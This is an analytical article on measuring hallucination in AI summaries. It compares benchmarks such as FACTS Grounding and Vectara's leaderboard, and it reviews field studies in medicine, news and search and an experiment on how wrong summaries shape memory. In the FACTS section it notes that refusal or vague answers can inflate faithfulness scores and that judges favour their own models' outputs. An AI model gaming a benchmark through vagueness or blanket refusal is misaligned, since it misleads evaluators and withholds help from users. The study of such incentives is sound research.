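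The order changes too. Of these nine models, the May 2025 version of R1 has the highest rate by HHEM but the third lowest by FaithJudge, while o3-mini has the lowest rate by HHEM and the fifth lowest by FaithJudge. Someone choosing between R1 and GPT-4o in 2025 would have picked GPT-4o based on Vectara's HHEM leaderboard and R1 based on its FaithJudge leaderboard. One possible reason for the changes is that FaithJudge is more tolerant of benign additions, since its annotated examples distinguish them from harmful errors. The other tasks and the harder articles could also have changed the order.

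## Reading FACTS Grounding, and why benchmarks disagree

Google introduced the FACTS Grounding benchmark in December 2024 to test whether models stay faithful to a supplied document. It tests other tasks as well as summarization, and its results differ sharply from Vectara's. GPT-4.1 has a lower inconsistency rate than GPT-5 on Vectara's new set, but on FACTS Grounding, 69.6% of GPT-5's answers passed, compared with 45.6% of GPT-4.1's.

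### Long answers to varied requests

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private. Each example consists of a document from the web, a user's request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000, the same limit as in Vectara's new set. About half the documents are medical or legal, and the rest concern technology, finance and retail.

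Vectara gives every model the same prompt, but for FACTS, hired writers wrote a separate request for each document. In one, a user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who now do the job. In another, a user asks for the results of a French study of pregnancies after 40, covering three kinds of complications. The researchers removed requests that required expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

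Plain requests for a summary make up 3.8% of the set. Another 29.7% ask the model to find something and summarise it, and 8.1% ask for a summary in a particular format or in simpler language. Altogether, about 42% involve summarising. The largest single category is finding facts, at 31.6%.

Models may have seen some of the documents in pretraining, since the documents come from the public web. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, and that people commonly use these models to answer new questions about documents the models have already seen.

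### Two tests for each answer

LLM judges first decide whether each answer deals adequately with the request, then whether it is grounded, meaning that the prompt supports every claim that needs support. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The final score is the percentage of answers that pass both tests, averaged over the judges.

The first test exists because an answer can be faithful to its source and still useless. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges". The annual report surely supports that, but it doesn't explain why revenue fell.

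Refusing altogether works even better than vagueness if faithfulness is all that counts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted invented facts in a shortened version of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and gave four models questions about it. Some questions asked for a planted fact, some for an inference from the facts, and some for things that the text never mentioned. The models answered once under an ordinary instruction and once under a stricter one that included "Don't make it up". These are some of GPT-5 mini's results, in per cent, with the text at its maximum length of 272,000 tokens:

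| Position of the facts | Instruction | Facts found | Correct inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Ordinary | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| | Strict | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Clustered in the middle | Ordinary | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| | Strict | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the last row, the model has a perfect faithfulness score but answered none of the questions about the planted facts correctly. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute this to refusal and point out that a model that refused every question would always score 100% for faithfulness. Each figure in the table comes from only ten questions. Refusals on this scale are unlikely in FACTS, because its documents are at most about an eighth as long. The strict instruction also doesn't affect every model this way. In a larger set of trials at full length, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 97% of the facts with the instruction and 99% without it, though its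 faithfulness didn't improve either.

Benchmarks treat refusals differently, which can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model receives 100 documents, declines 30 of them, and makes an unsupported claim in 7 of its 70 answers. If refusals count as faithful, it would score 93%. On Vectara's leaderboard, it would have an inconsistency rate of 10% and an answer rate of 70%. On FACTS Grounding, it would score 63%, assuming the judges caught every refusal and error.

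If the same model also answers the other 30 and makes an unsupported claim in 9 of them, its faithfulness score falls to 84% and its Vectara rate rises to 16%. But its FACTS score rises from 63% to 84%. Of the three methods, only FACTS scoring gives the developer a reason to make the model answer.

The first version of the FACTS adequacy test was lenient. An answer failed only if all three judges rejected it, a rule Jacovi and colleagues chose to keep the emphasis on grounding. The test lowered the nine models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, enough to move Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The researchers also checked the judges against 450 answers that people had labelled, and their figures seem to mean that individual judges missed 63% to 81% of the inadequate ones. Because all three judges had to agree, the test couldn't catch more inadequate answers than the most lenient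 judge did. A model could therefore still raise its score somewhat by being vague, as long as it was less vague than the reply about revenue.

### New judges in version 2

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used models from three companies because judges tend to favour their own writing. In this test, the judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average.

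The wording of the judges' instructions mattered much more. GPT-4o passed 94% of the answers that people had labelled ungrounded when asked to judge each answer as a whole, and 32% when told to label every sentence and be strict. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven versions of the instructions and kept the best one for each judge.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues released version 2 in December 2025 and described it in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). They kept the same examples but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' instructions. To choose the new combination, they compared old and new judges on 320 human-labelled answers. The table converts their published precision and recall into sensitivity (here, the share of ungrounded answers that a judge fails) and specificity.

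| Judge | Used in | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Share of the 320 answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 14.7 | 98.8 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 29.4 | 88.5 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 27.9 | 78.6 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 48.5 | 83.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 64.1 |
| Human labels | | | | 78.8 |

The old judges passed an average of 85.9% of these answers, and the new ones pass 70.3%, so changing the judges would lower the score by almost 16 points for the same answers. The new judges catch far more of the ungrounded answers but also fail more of the grounded ones. On this sample, the old average was about seven points too high, and the new one is about eight points too low.

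Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led version 1 in December 2024 with 83.6%, plus or minus 1.8 points. The best score in the version 2 paper is 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges changed between versions, so the lower score doesn't mean that models became less faithful in the intervening year.

Individual models' scores changed by about as much as expected from the 320 answers. The *FACTS Grounding* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, presumably from version 1. In version 2, the two models scored 74.2% and 69.9%, which is 13.6 and 15.4 points lower.

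### Scores in December 2025

These are some of Cheng and colleagues' results. The margins are 95% intervals, and the last column is the overall FACTS score, an average of four different tests.

| Model | Grounding (%) | Overall FACTS score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 68.8 |
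| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 51.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 ± 2.3 | 50.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 52.0 |

The three models just below Gemini 2.5 Pro are too close to rank. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored nearly 20 points below GPT-5. Both differences are larger than sampling error can easily explain.

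A score of 69.0% means that the judges failed 31% of the answers, on average. The share of unsupported claims could be much smaller. If each answer contained 20 claims, errors were independent and every failure was due to an unsupported claim, about 1.8% of the claims would be unsupported. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article for journalists, opens with the claim that even the best models get facts wrong roughly one time in three. That is fair for questions with a single right answer, but not for long answers, where one unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

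The overall score is even less useful for judging summaries because it also counts the other three tests, which cover questions about images, questions answered from memory, and questions that require a web search. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had all answered wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro leads overall mainly because of its results on memory and search. o3 scores slightly higher than GPT-4.1 overall but nine points lower on grounding.

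Different models still led on grounding and overall on 25 March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. GPT-5.2 had the best grounding score, 76.17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best overall score, 67.71%. GPT-5.2's two-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score is within the margin of error. Both March leaders are older than the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models on Vectara's October board.

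Google has an interest in the results, since it enters its own models and supplies one of the two judges. Hacks/Hackers also advises caution about who does the measuring. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle holds the private examples, tests the models and publishes the results. Keeping the examples private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but Google also owns Kaggle.

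### Why GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 change places

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all do much better on FACTS Grounding than on Vectara's leaderboard. All four had inconsistency rates above 10% on Vectara's new set in November 2025, yet they beat GPT-4.1 on FACTS Grounding by at least nine points. The 24-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 is the largest, so it is a good case for comparing the possible causes.

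#### What counts as a failure

Both benchmarks fail a whole answer rather than counting its faulty claims, so the unit of scoring can't explain the reversal. HHEM gives the entire summary one score, in which a small error may have little weight, but the original FACTS judges checked the answer sentence by sentence, and the new instruction is only a slight revision. FACTS Grounding is therefore probably stricter on a long answer with one small fault. That would lower GPT-4.1's score more than GPT-5's only if GPT-4.1 made more errors of that kind.

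The test for adequacy is also unlikely to explain much of the gap. In version 1, it lowered no model's score by more than 2.9 points on average. It may lower scores more now that there are only two judges, but Cheng and colleagues' table combines inadequate and ungrounded answers in one score. They do separate the two kinds of failure in their image test, where Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68.4% of the time against 59.9%), but GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against 57.3%). Their combined scores were only two points apart. A similar breakdown for grounding would show whether GPT-4.1 said too little or made too much up.

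#### The judges

A judge that errs equally often on both models can't reverse their order unless it does worse than chance. So if the judges caused the reversal, at least one of them must have erred more often on one model than on the other.

GPT-5 is both a judge and one of the models being tested. If it favours its own answers by about 3 points, as the earlier judges did on average, its final score would rise by only about 1.5 points, because Gemini 2.5 Flash supplies the other half of the score. This is far too little to explain 24 points.

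Judges can also be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, as Fiedler found with biology questions. Something similar may have happened here with o3. On the 320 labelled answers, the two new judges failed an average of 58% of the 68 ungrounded ones. At that rate, they would fail 58% of a model's answers even if every one were ungrounded, but they failed 63.8% of o3's. With so few ungrounded answers in the sample, the 58% could be off by about ten points, but it's hard to believe that nearly all of o3's answers were ungrounded. Either the judges were harsher on o3 than on the sample, or many of its answers failed for not meeting the request. The same could be true of GPT-4.1 to a lesser degree.

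#### Longer answers

Vectara tells models to keep a summary within 20% of the source's length, while FACTS Grounding requests call for long answers and set no general limit. Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, so length is a good explanation for the much higher overall failure rates on FACTS Grounding.

There is some direct evidence that limiting length helps. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) report that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30% without retraining.

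Length could also reverse the order of two models if one writes much more when it has no limit. But GPT-4.1's answers would need about 2.2 times as many claims as GPT-5's to produce the two scores, assuming equally reliable claims and independent errors. Cheng and colleagues' table doesn't include answer lengths, but anyone could measure them on the public examples.

#### Different tasks and settings

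Differences between the tasks are a more promising explanation. Many FACTS requests require the model to find a few relevant passages and combine them. Models that reason before answering may be better at this, and GPT-4.1 isn't one of them. In an open-ended summary, the model has less to search for and more freedom to condense, reword and add background, which is where Vectara found that DeepSeek-R1 lost points. However, o3 also reasons first and did worse than GPT-4.1, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

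FaithJudge, which also covers question answering and uses an LLM judge, gives results similar to those of FACTS Grounding. It ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro well ahead of GPT-4.1, while Vectara's old HHEM leaderboard ranked GPT-4.1 between the two Gemini models. The mix of tasks could explain this disagreement, but a difference in what LLM judges and HHEM flag would explain it equally well.

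A model's score on a single benchmark can also depend on how much reasoning it does. On Vectara's old set, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 when set to high reasoning effort and worse when set to minimal effort. Cheng and colleagues list one GPT-5 score without an effort level, so different settings could explain some of the disagreement.

Task mix and answer length seem the most likely main causes of the disagreement, but it is also a serious possibility that the judges treat models differently. Researchers could separate these causes by running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the 860 public FACTS examples at fixed effort levels, with and without Vectara's length limit, and having both HHEM and the FACTS judges grade every answer. Length would be responsible if GPT-5's lead disappeared under the limit, and the judges would be responsible if it disappeared only when HHEM graded the answers. About 360 of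 the public examples involve summarising, which is enough to show whether a 24-point gap also exists for summaries, but the 33 or so plain requests for a summary would be too few.

Until someone runs such a test, the benchmark closer to the intended use is the better guide. Vectara's is closer for short summaries of whole documents. A lawyer who asks a model specific questions about a contract and expects full answers would learn more from FACTS Grounding.

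## Error rates in medicine, science, news and search

Benchmarks give every model the same documents and instructions. Field studies examine what a system wrote about real consultations, research papers, news stories or web searches, and some also grade how much each error matters. The error rates published in field studies range from under 2% to over 70%. In medicine, at least, much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

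### Consultation notes and emergency visits

The lowest well-known rate comes from notes that a language model drafted from transcripts of consultations. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes. The clinicians found something the transcript did not support in 191 sentences (1.47%). They judged 84 of these errors major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They also checked the transcripts' 49,590 sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), with 286 of these omissions major.

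These rates are averages over 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps, so they don't describe any one product. The team refined the prompts and steps, which brought major errors below the rates earlier researchers had reported for human note-takers. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, which makes note-writing software for doctors.

A San Francisco study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), reports an error rate that looks much higher. The researchers picked 100 emergency visits at random and had two models turn the doctor's note from each visit, typically about 800 words long, into a discharge summary. The prompt told the models not to add anything that wasn't in the note. Two resident doctors checked each summary independently, and a senior doctor settled the disagreements they could not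 resolve.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the note | 10% | 36% |
| Unsupported addition | 42% | 64% |
| Omission of relevant information | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

Both models date from June 2023, so the figures are not a guide to current systems, but the reasons for the errors are still informative. The doctors' comments list 48 unsupported additions by GPT-4. In 15, the model had filled a gap left by the hospital's software, which had removed identifying details from the notes for research and had evidently removed some symptoms and diagnoses too. Another 24 were follow-up appointments, instructions or warnings about when to come back. Many of these suited the patient's condition, but the doctor's note did not mention them. Excluding these two kinds of addition raises the share of error-free summaries from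 33% to 47%.

GPT-4's additions were therefore concentrated where the source lacked information or where a discharge summary normally has an entry. This is the pattern to expect if Kalai and colleagues are right about guessing, although Williams and colleagues did not set out to test that argument. Given complete notes, the same model would probably have a rate below 42%.

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (August 2026) studied Epic IP Insights, a tool in Epic's hospital records software that hospitals already use to summarise a patient's earlier notes. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers collected 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals. An automatic detector split 671 of them into 40,452 small clinical statements and flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinated.

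Doctors checked the detector on only five summaries, containing 295 statements, and agreed with it on all but nine, or about 97%. Five summaries are too few to show whether the detector overcounts or undercounts errors. If it behaved the same way elsewhere, the true error rate would be nearer 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all errors it had missed.

### Why the rates differ more than tenfold

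The disagreement extends beyond these three studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It was created partly because researchers differ so much in what they report.

Dividing the errors by the number of documents makes the studies more comparable. The last column counts contradictions and unsupported additions together but leaves out omissions.

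| Study | Unit | Published rate | Errors per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence of the note | 1.47% | 0.42 |
| Williams and colleagues (GPT-4) | Whole summary | 42% | 0.58 |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Small clinical statement | 11.79% | 7.1 |

The first two published rates differ almost thirtyfold, but the number of errors per document is similar. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences, with an error rate of 1.47% per sentence. If the errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one, so a doctor who read 1.47% as the chance that a note is wrong would greatly underestimate the risk.

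The unit does not explain the third row. The hospital tool averaged about 60 statements and seven flags per summary, so most summaries contained at least one flag unless the flags were heavily concentrated. Yesil Science's headline might instead suggest that the tool goes wrong in only one summary out of eight.

Several other differences could account for the seven flags. The tool drew on a hospital record with many notes by many people, where dates and doses change, while the other two systems each summarised a single conversation or note. A single mistake, such as attaching a test result to the wrong admission, can also produce several flags. Doctors did the checking in the first two studies, while the third relied on software. To separate these causes, researchers would need the same doctors to apply one definition of error to a sample from all three systems.

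### Errors that could harm a patient

Williams and colleagues had a senior emergency doctor score every GPT-4 error for its potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average score was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher.

The worst error, at 6, was an addition. The research software had removed the diagnosis, a migraine, from a note, and GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke". In ordinary use the note would have included the diagnosis, so this error might not have happened, but a garbled recording can leave the same kind of gap. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that the hospital had activated its emergency procedure for strokes, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye.

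Omissions may do more total damage than additions, although additions attract most of the attention. The average omission scored 0.67 for harm and the average addition 0.42, and there were also more omissions (64 against 48). Omissions therefore account for about 68% of the total harm score, though this is a rough calculation because a score of 6 is not simply twice as bad as a score of 3.

In Asgari and colleagues' study, clinicians judged 44% of unsupported sentences to be major errors, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the notes still contained more than three major omissions for every major unsupported sentence.

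It is hard to judge how serious these error rates are without a human comparison. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), clinicians rated automated notes and physicians' own notes for patients moving out of emergency care. For correctness, 65% of the ratings for automated notes were 5 out of 5, compared with 91% for physicians' notes. The average patient safety ratings were 4.06 for automated notes and 4.50 for physicians' notes. Models have improved since then. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

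In Williams and colleagues' study, additions and contradictions were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were most common in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. These results suggest that a doctor with little time should focus on checking those sections.

### Research findings that grow in the summary

A summary of a research paper can report every number correctly and still overstate the findings. Suppose a trial found that 60 hospital patients who took a drug slept longer than patients who did not. "The drug improves sleep" extends the result from those patients to everyone and from the past to the present. "Doctors should prescribe the drug for poor sleep" turns the result into advice.

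Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models for overgeneralisation in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They counted a summary as overgeneralised only if its conclusion was broader than the one in the original text. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Claude models did best, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

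The models' summaries were also more likely than human-written science summaries to contain a broad generalisation, with odds 4.85 times as high. The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio might suggest. If 10% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, for example, 35% of the models' summaries would, which is 3.5 times as many.

Models told to avoid inaccuracies were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise as models simply asked for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend using a low temperature and a prompt that requires the past tense, which keeps the summary tied to what the researchers observed.

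How much these errors matter is debatable. Changing "was effective" to "is effective" is a small step that scientists often take themselves, and many readers will allow for it. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a 90-year-old needs to know that the trial enrolled nobody over 65. Ding and colleagues allow a summary to make a weaker claim than its source but not a stronger one, so they count both the change of tense and the missing age limit as inconsistencies. A rate of 73% on this measure therefore can't be compared with a rate for invented facts.

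### Questions about the news

For *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and BBC journalists graded the answers. They found a significant problem in 51% of the answers. Among the answers that cited BBC articles, 19% introduced a factual error, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article.

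The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to repeat the exercise on a larger scale and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages.

| Problem | Answers affected |
|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 45% |
| Serious fault in the sourcing, such as a missing or misleading citation | 31% |
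| Major inaccuracy, including invented or outdated details | 20% |

Less than half of the headline figure concerns false statements. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, by far the worst result of the four, largely because of its sourcing.

The BBC's tests date from December 2024 and the larger study's from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the versions tested. The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for readers and want them to credit and link to their work, so they have a reason to grade sourcing strictly. This matters less for the most obvious errors. For example, Gemini told the BBC that Britain's National Health Service advises people not to start vaping and to use other methods if they want to quit smoking, when the service recommends vaping as one way to quit.

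### Google's AI Overviews

Far more people see the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, Petrova (2026) reports that about one claim in nine lacks support in the pages the overview cites.

The figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, who sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. These were the results:

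| The cited pages | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Support it only by inference or in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Conflict with one another | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023) |
| Contradict it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the craft loops around it without entering orbit) |
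| Do not address it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11.0%. Counting only contradictions would give 2.7%, and requiring direct support would give 15.4%. The researchers call the last group "omitted", but it consists of unsupported claims that the overviews added, not facts they left out. Each overview contains about 13 claims, so a rate of 11.0% means about 1.4 unsupported claims per overview.

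Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each row, and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 verdicts in the last three rows, so false alarms seem to be rare. The model was too lenient in both of the verdicts they disagreed with. One of these was among the 20 claims from the first row, which covers 85% of all claims, so even a small rate of missed errors there could add several percentage points to the 11.0%.

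Another limitation has the opposite effect. The researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and similar sites, although these three alone accounted for almost 13% of citations. A claim supported only by a video would therefore appear in the last row.

The sample also differs from what many people search for. More than a third of the overviews were about sport and only 74 were about health. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did not grade how serious each error was, although naming the wrong ticket seller matters much less than giving the wrong dose.

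### Failures of search and failures of summarising

An assistant that searches before it writes can fail in ways that benchmarks with a supplied document don't test. If someone asks in spring whether the Solvik footbridge is open, and the search returns only the news item about its closure, the answer "The bridge is closed" would be faithful to that item but might be months out of date. Better search, rather than better summarising, could fix this.

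The BBC's examples include errors of both types. In December 2024, ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as a member of the Hamas leadership five months after his assassination, probably because it relied on an outdated page or outdated training data. Gemini's answer about vaping looks more like a misreport of current advice. But the journalists graded only the finished answers, and nobody can sort all the errors this way without the pages each assistant used. The 45% figure therefore isn't an inconsistency rate for summaries.

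The study of AI Overviews comes closer to measuring summarising errors because it compares claims with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of claims. In those cases the search had found relevant material and the model misreported it, which is a failure of summarising. The pages did not address another 7.0% of claims, for a mix of reasons. The model may have added a claim from memory, taken it from a page it did not cite, or used a video that the researchers could not check.

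Better sources would not necessarily help with either group. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the quality of the sources had little relation to whether they supported the claims. The sites that the overviews cited already scored higher for credibility than the ordinary results on the same page (0.73 compared with 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1).

In hospitals, retrieval can leave most of a patient's record unread. Yesil Science reports that Epic's tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes and calls this cherry-picking. That figure doesn't prove that the summaries missed anything important, since hospital records contain many routine and repeated notes. But a summary could match every note the tool read and still omit an allergy recorded in one it didn't read. Repeated summaries also differed. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning both times, so a doctor who has checked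 one version can't rely on the next.

To tell the two failures apart in their own system, developers need to save the text that the search step gave the model. They can then check whether the answer matches that text and whether the text contained what the user needed.

### What readers do with a fluent error

Hospitals and police forces often rely on a person to catch mistakes in a summary before it is filed. That person may have been present at the event and may check the summary from memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether a wrong summary changes what such a person remembers.

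SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study in which researchers first measured how often AI summaries of a simple event go wrong. They used two 25-second animated videos in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both videos five times. All 20 summaries contained errors, between 7 and 21 each, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles.

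These are not general error rates for either model, because the sample is tiny and a model must recognise what is happening in a video before it can summarise it. The prompt also asked for at least 300 words on 25 seconds of film, which may have encouraged padding.

The second part of the study was an experiment on people. It adapted a method from the 1970s, when the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed that misleading information after an event can alter what witnesses report. Participants watched one of the two videos, which differed only in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. The researchers had planted the wrong sign so that the summaries would otherwise match. Participants then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

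The analysis included 328 participants. Among those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. The difference is 38.8 points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points if the groups were equal in size.

Participants remembered the rest of the video well. They answered the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, and 96.6% remembered that the accident happened in daylight, a detail the summary did not mention.

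The experiment doesn't necessarily show that misleading summaries changed people's memories. Someone who never noticed the sign would have had only the summary to go on, and would have given the same wrong answer as someone whose memory had changed. The experiment also compared misleading summaries with accurate ones, so part of the gap may come from accurate summaries reminding people of the sign. The practical result is much the same for an institution that relies on the witness, because the person who should have corrected the error repeats it.

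#### Labels and scepticism

The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian article *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* that, among those who read about the wrong sign, 46.3% of the AI group and 43.4% of the transcriber group answered correctly. The difference is not statistically significant. With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error is around 15 points, so a label could still have a modest benefit that this experiment was too small to detect, but it could not have removed most of the effect.

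Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) also reports that neither participants' trust in AI nor their experience with it made a clear difference. But a label that names the writer is weaker than a warning that the text may contain errors, and much weaker than a warning to check the road sign. The experiment does not show whether either warning would work.

Research on shopping also suggests that general scepticism gives little protection. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Even so, the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as their rankings indicated. Some followed a summary they had marked as unhelpful. The study concludes that making users more suspicious may not help, because they are suspicious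 already and don't notice the influence. It suggests prompting them to consider how the summary affected their decision, but did not test this.

A summary can also sway people without stating anything false. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which participants said they would buy a product 83.7% of the time after reading an AI summary of a positive review, compared with 52.3% after reading the original. The researchers attribute the difference to subtle changes in framing.
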